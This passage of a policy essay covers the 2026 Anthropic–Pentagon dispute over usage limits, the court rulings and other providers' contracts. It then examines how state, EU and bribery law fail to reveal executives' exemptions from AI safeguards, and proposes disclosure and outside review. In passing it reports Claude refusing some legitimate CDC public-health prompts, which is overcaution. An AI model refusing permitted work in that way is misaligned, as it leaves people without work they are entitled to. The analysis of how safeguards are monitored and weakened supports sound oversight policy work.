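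These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

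Anthropic's chief executive refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, but argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

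The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict what the military may lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition. That would be a serious problem in combat. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

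On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the designation rested on two laws. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

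On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a 2–1 ruling that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

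The dispute was still open in late November 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the second designation stands. Lin's ruling covers the first designation and the wider ban, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would likely appeal.

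### What other providers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google signed a deal in April. The full Google contract is classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relies on a report by The Information that cites an anonymous source. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes more of the reported terms.

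| Provider | Permitted use | Stated limits | Control of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Whatever its military usage policy allowed | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trained the model but could not watch or change it after delivery |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | OpenAI runs and updates them |
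| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |

thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language for such a contract. It soon became common. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

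Anthropic's contract had the firmer prohibitions, but the company had no way to enforce them. OpenAI accepted broader wording but kept its classifiers and involved its own security-cleared staff in the work. OpenAI argues that this arrangement protects the same limits better, and that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons laws in force when it was signed, even if those laws later change. The argument is reasonable, since a classifier can block a request that a contract only forbids. But outsiders don't know what the classifiers block, or whether OpenAI would risk the contract by enforcing a limit against the Pentagon's wishes.

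Google reportedly has a duty to adjust its filters, so an employee who weakened one could say that the government had asked for it, and colleagues without security clearance couldn't check. A second cleared employee should confirm each request with a named Pentagon official, using contact details that did not come from the first employee. Google may already do something like this.

Anthropic and OpenAI made their policy decisions openly, so people can judge those decisions on their merits. Google may have reviewed its decision just as carefully inside the company, but the public can't tell.

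### What the law requires of leaders

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal governance and how developers protect unreleased model weights from both insiders and outsiders. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

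A corrupt exemption would rarely count as a critical safety incident. The definition covers unauthorized access to weights, but only when it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. If an executive sold a hacking group access to an unfiltered model, the developer might not have to report it until it led to a disaster.

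New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with insiders more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 4.4 calls for measures against insider threats, such as background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. These checks help prevent theft, but they would do little to stop a chief executive or a salesperson from arranging an exemption for a released model.

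Other parts of the code come closer. Signatories must assign board-level responsibility for overseeing serious risks. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and must update it if they have reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Exempting hundreds of customers might require an update, but a single exemption probably would not.

Both laws partly exempt military deals. The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

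A published safety framework binds a company's leaders only until they change it. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, says the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. The change came the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* reports that Anthropic said the two were unrelated, and describes that claim as hard to believe. The timing alone doesn't show whether they were related, especially since such a change usually takes more than a few days to prepare.

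SB 53 lets a developer materially change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This prevents leaders from rewriting the framework in secret, but they can still secretly make an exception for one customer if the framework allows it.

### What bribery law reaches

Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act makes a company liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business or a business advantage. It applies to companies that do at least part of their business in the UK, including foreign ones. The company faces an unlimited fine unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

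This mainly puts pressure on the buyer. If a British company hired a consultant who bribed an AI provider's employee for an exemption, the company could be guilty under section 7, and the employee could be guilty of taking a bribe under a separate section. The provider would not be liable under section 7, because nobody paid the bribe on its behalf. Providers can use this in their contracts by requiring customers to have anti-bribery procedures that cover consultants and resellers.

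California's commercial bribery law also covers individual employees who corruptly accept something worth more than $250 from an outsider, without their employer's knowledge or consent, in return for using their position to benefit that outsider. An executive who secretly took shares from a customer could fall under it.

Neither law treats an ordinary commercial concession as bribery. If a customer pays the provider $100 million for a contract that includes weaker safeguards, the money goes to the company, which is entitled to sell its services. The deal may be reckless and may break a published promise, but the payment is lawful. A company can therefore openly sell the same change to the model that an engineer would go to prison for selling privately.

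### The missing duty to disclose exemptions

None of these rules appears to require a provider to disclose its exemptions, either to the public or confidentially to a regulator.

| Constraint | Could it reach a leader who takes a bribe? | Would it reveal an exemption for one customer? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only indirectly, through reporting channels and framework violations | No, unless it led to a reportable incident or made a public statement false |
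| RAISE Act | Only indirectly | Probably not, for similar reasons |
| EU Code of Practice | Only indirectly | Probably not, unless it changed the model's overall risk |
| Published frameworks | If the company enforces them against its leaders | Only if the company has promised to disclose exemptions |
| Bribery law | Yes | Only in an investigation or trial |

SB 53 comes closest to covering this case. It requires developers to publish generally applicable restrictions on how people may use a model, but not special terms for individual customers. However, it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A provider may therefore break the law if it says that every customer's requests pass through its biological classifier when its leaders have exempted a large customer. A provider that says only that it uses "appropriate safeguards"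 runs little risk, so the law gives providers a reason to avoid precise statements, which are the only ones outsiders can check.

A modest disclosure rule could require a provider to tell a regulator each quarter how many exemptions are in effect for each safeguard, how many it granted after a reviewer had refused, and how many went to customers whose contracts exceeded a certain size. The regulator would not need customers' names unless something looked wrong. The count of overruled refusals would be the most useful, because it directly measures how often the provider overrides its reviewers.

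### Reviewing executives' decisions from outside

The leading companies have outside review, but it mostly covers models and risk reports. A safety committee under OpenAI's nonprofit parent can require the company to halt a release. Anthropic has a trust that can demand outside review of its risk reports. Neither arrangement clearly covers exempting one customer from safeguards. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any.

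A reviewer of exemptions would need to read the register itself, since executives could leave an awkward case out of a summary. Someone the chief executive can't dismiss should appoint the reviewer. Independent board members are the obvious choice, but if the founder controls the board, a regulator or industry body would be better.

Reviewing every override would take little time. If a provider grants 480 exemptions a year and 5 percent of them come from leaders overruling a refusal, the reviewer would read 24 a year, or two a month. The signed-settings system could send these cases to the reviewer automatically and hold the riskiest ones until an independent director signs.

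Leaders could still evade this by making clear to staff that they don't want refusals, so there is nothing to overrule. So the reviewer should also look at large contracts approved unusually quickly and speak privately with the people who assessed them.

### Should management and elected governments decide alone?

Managers have good reasons to want the final say over safeguards. They know their customers, answer to the company's owners, and can act faster than an outside committee. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. If every such change needed an outsider's permission, public-health work might be delayed for weeks.

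Outside reviewers can also be wrong. They may know less about the model than the company does. Like a provider's own reviewers, they may refuse too much for fear of blame. Some would have political views about customers such as the military.

Most of this is an argument against requiring an outsider's permission, and it has much less force against letting an outsider review the exemption afterwards. The CDC could have had its exemption the same day, and a reviewer could have read the file the next month. Waiting for an independent signature seems justified only for exemptions whose harm would be hard to undo, such as unfiltered access to a model that can help with biological weapons.

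The case for deferring to elected governments is stronger, particularly on defense. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. The appeals court's majority made this argument, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. A company that can refuse surveillance could later refuse something vital for worse reasons.

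Still, the government is also the customer in these contracts, so the Pentagon is not a neutral regulator when it asks a provider to relax a limit on its own use. Legislatures and courts are part of elected government too, but legislatures have done little so far. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" permits a great deal when lawmakers have not yet considered what the technology can do.

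Leaders may also approve a removal because they fear punishment. In its request for a rehearing, covered in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point applies to any provider. Approval given for fear of losing other business is weak evidence that leaders think the removal is safe. The risk assessment should therefore record any threat or deadline that came with the request to remove the safeguard.

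Elected governments can reasonably decide which uses of AI are lawful, and a supplier that disagrees can decline the work. Both can do this without hiding the resulting exemptions from everyone else. Where the details must stay secret, a legislative committee or an inspector general with the right clearance could read them. Companies have an even weaker claim to secrecy when the customer is private, because no democratic authority backs the decision.
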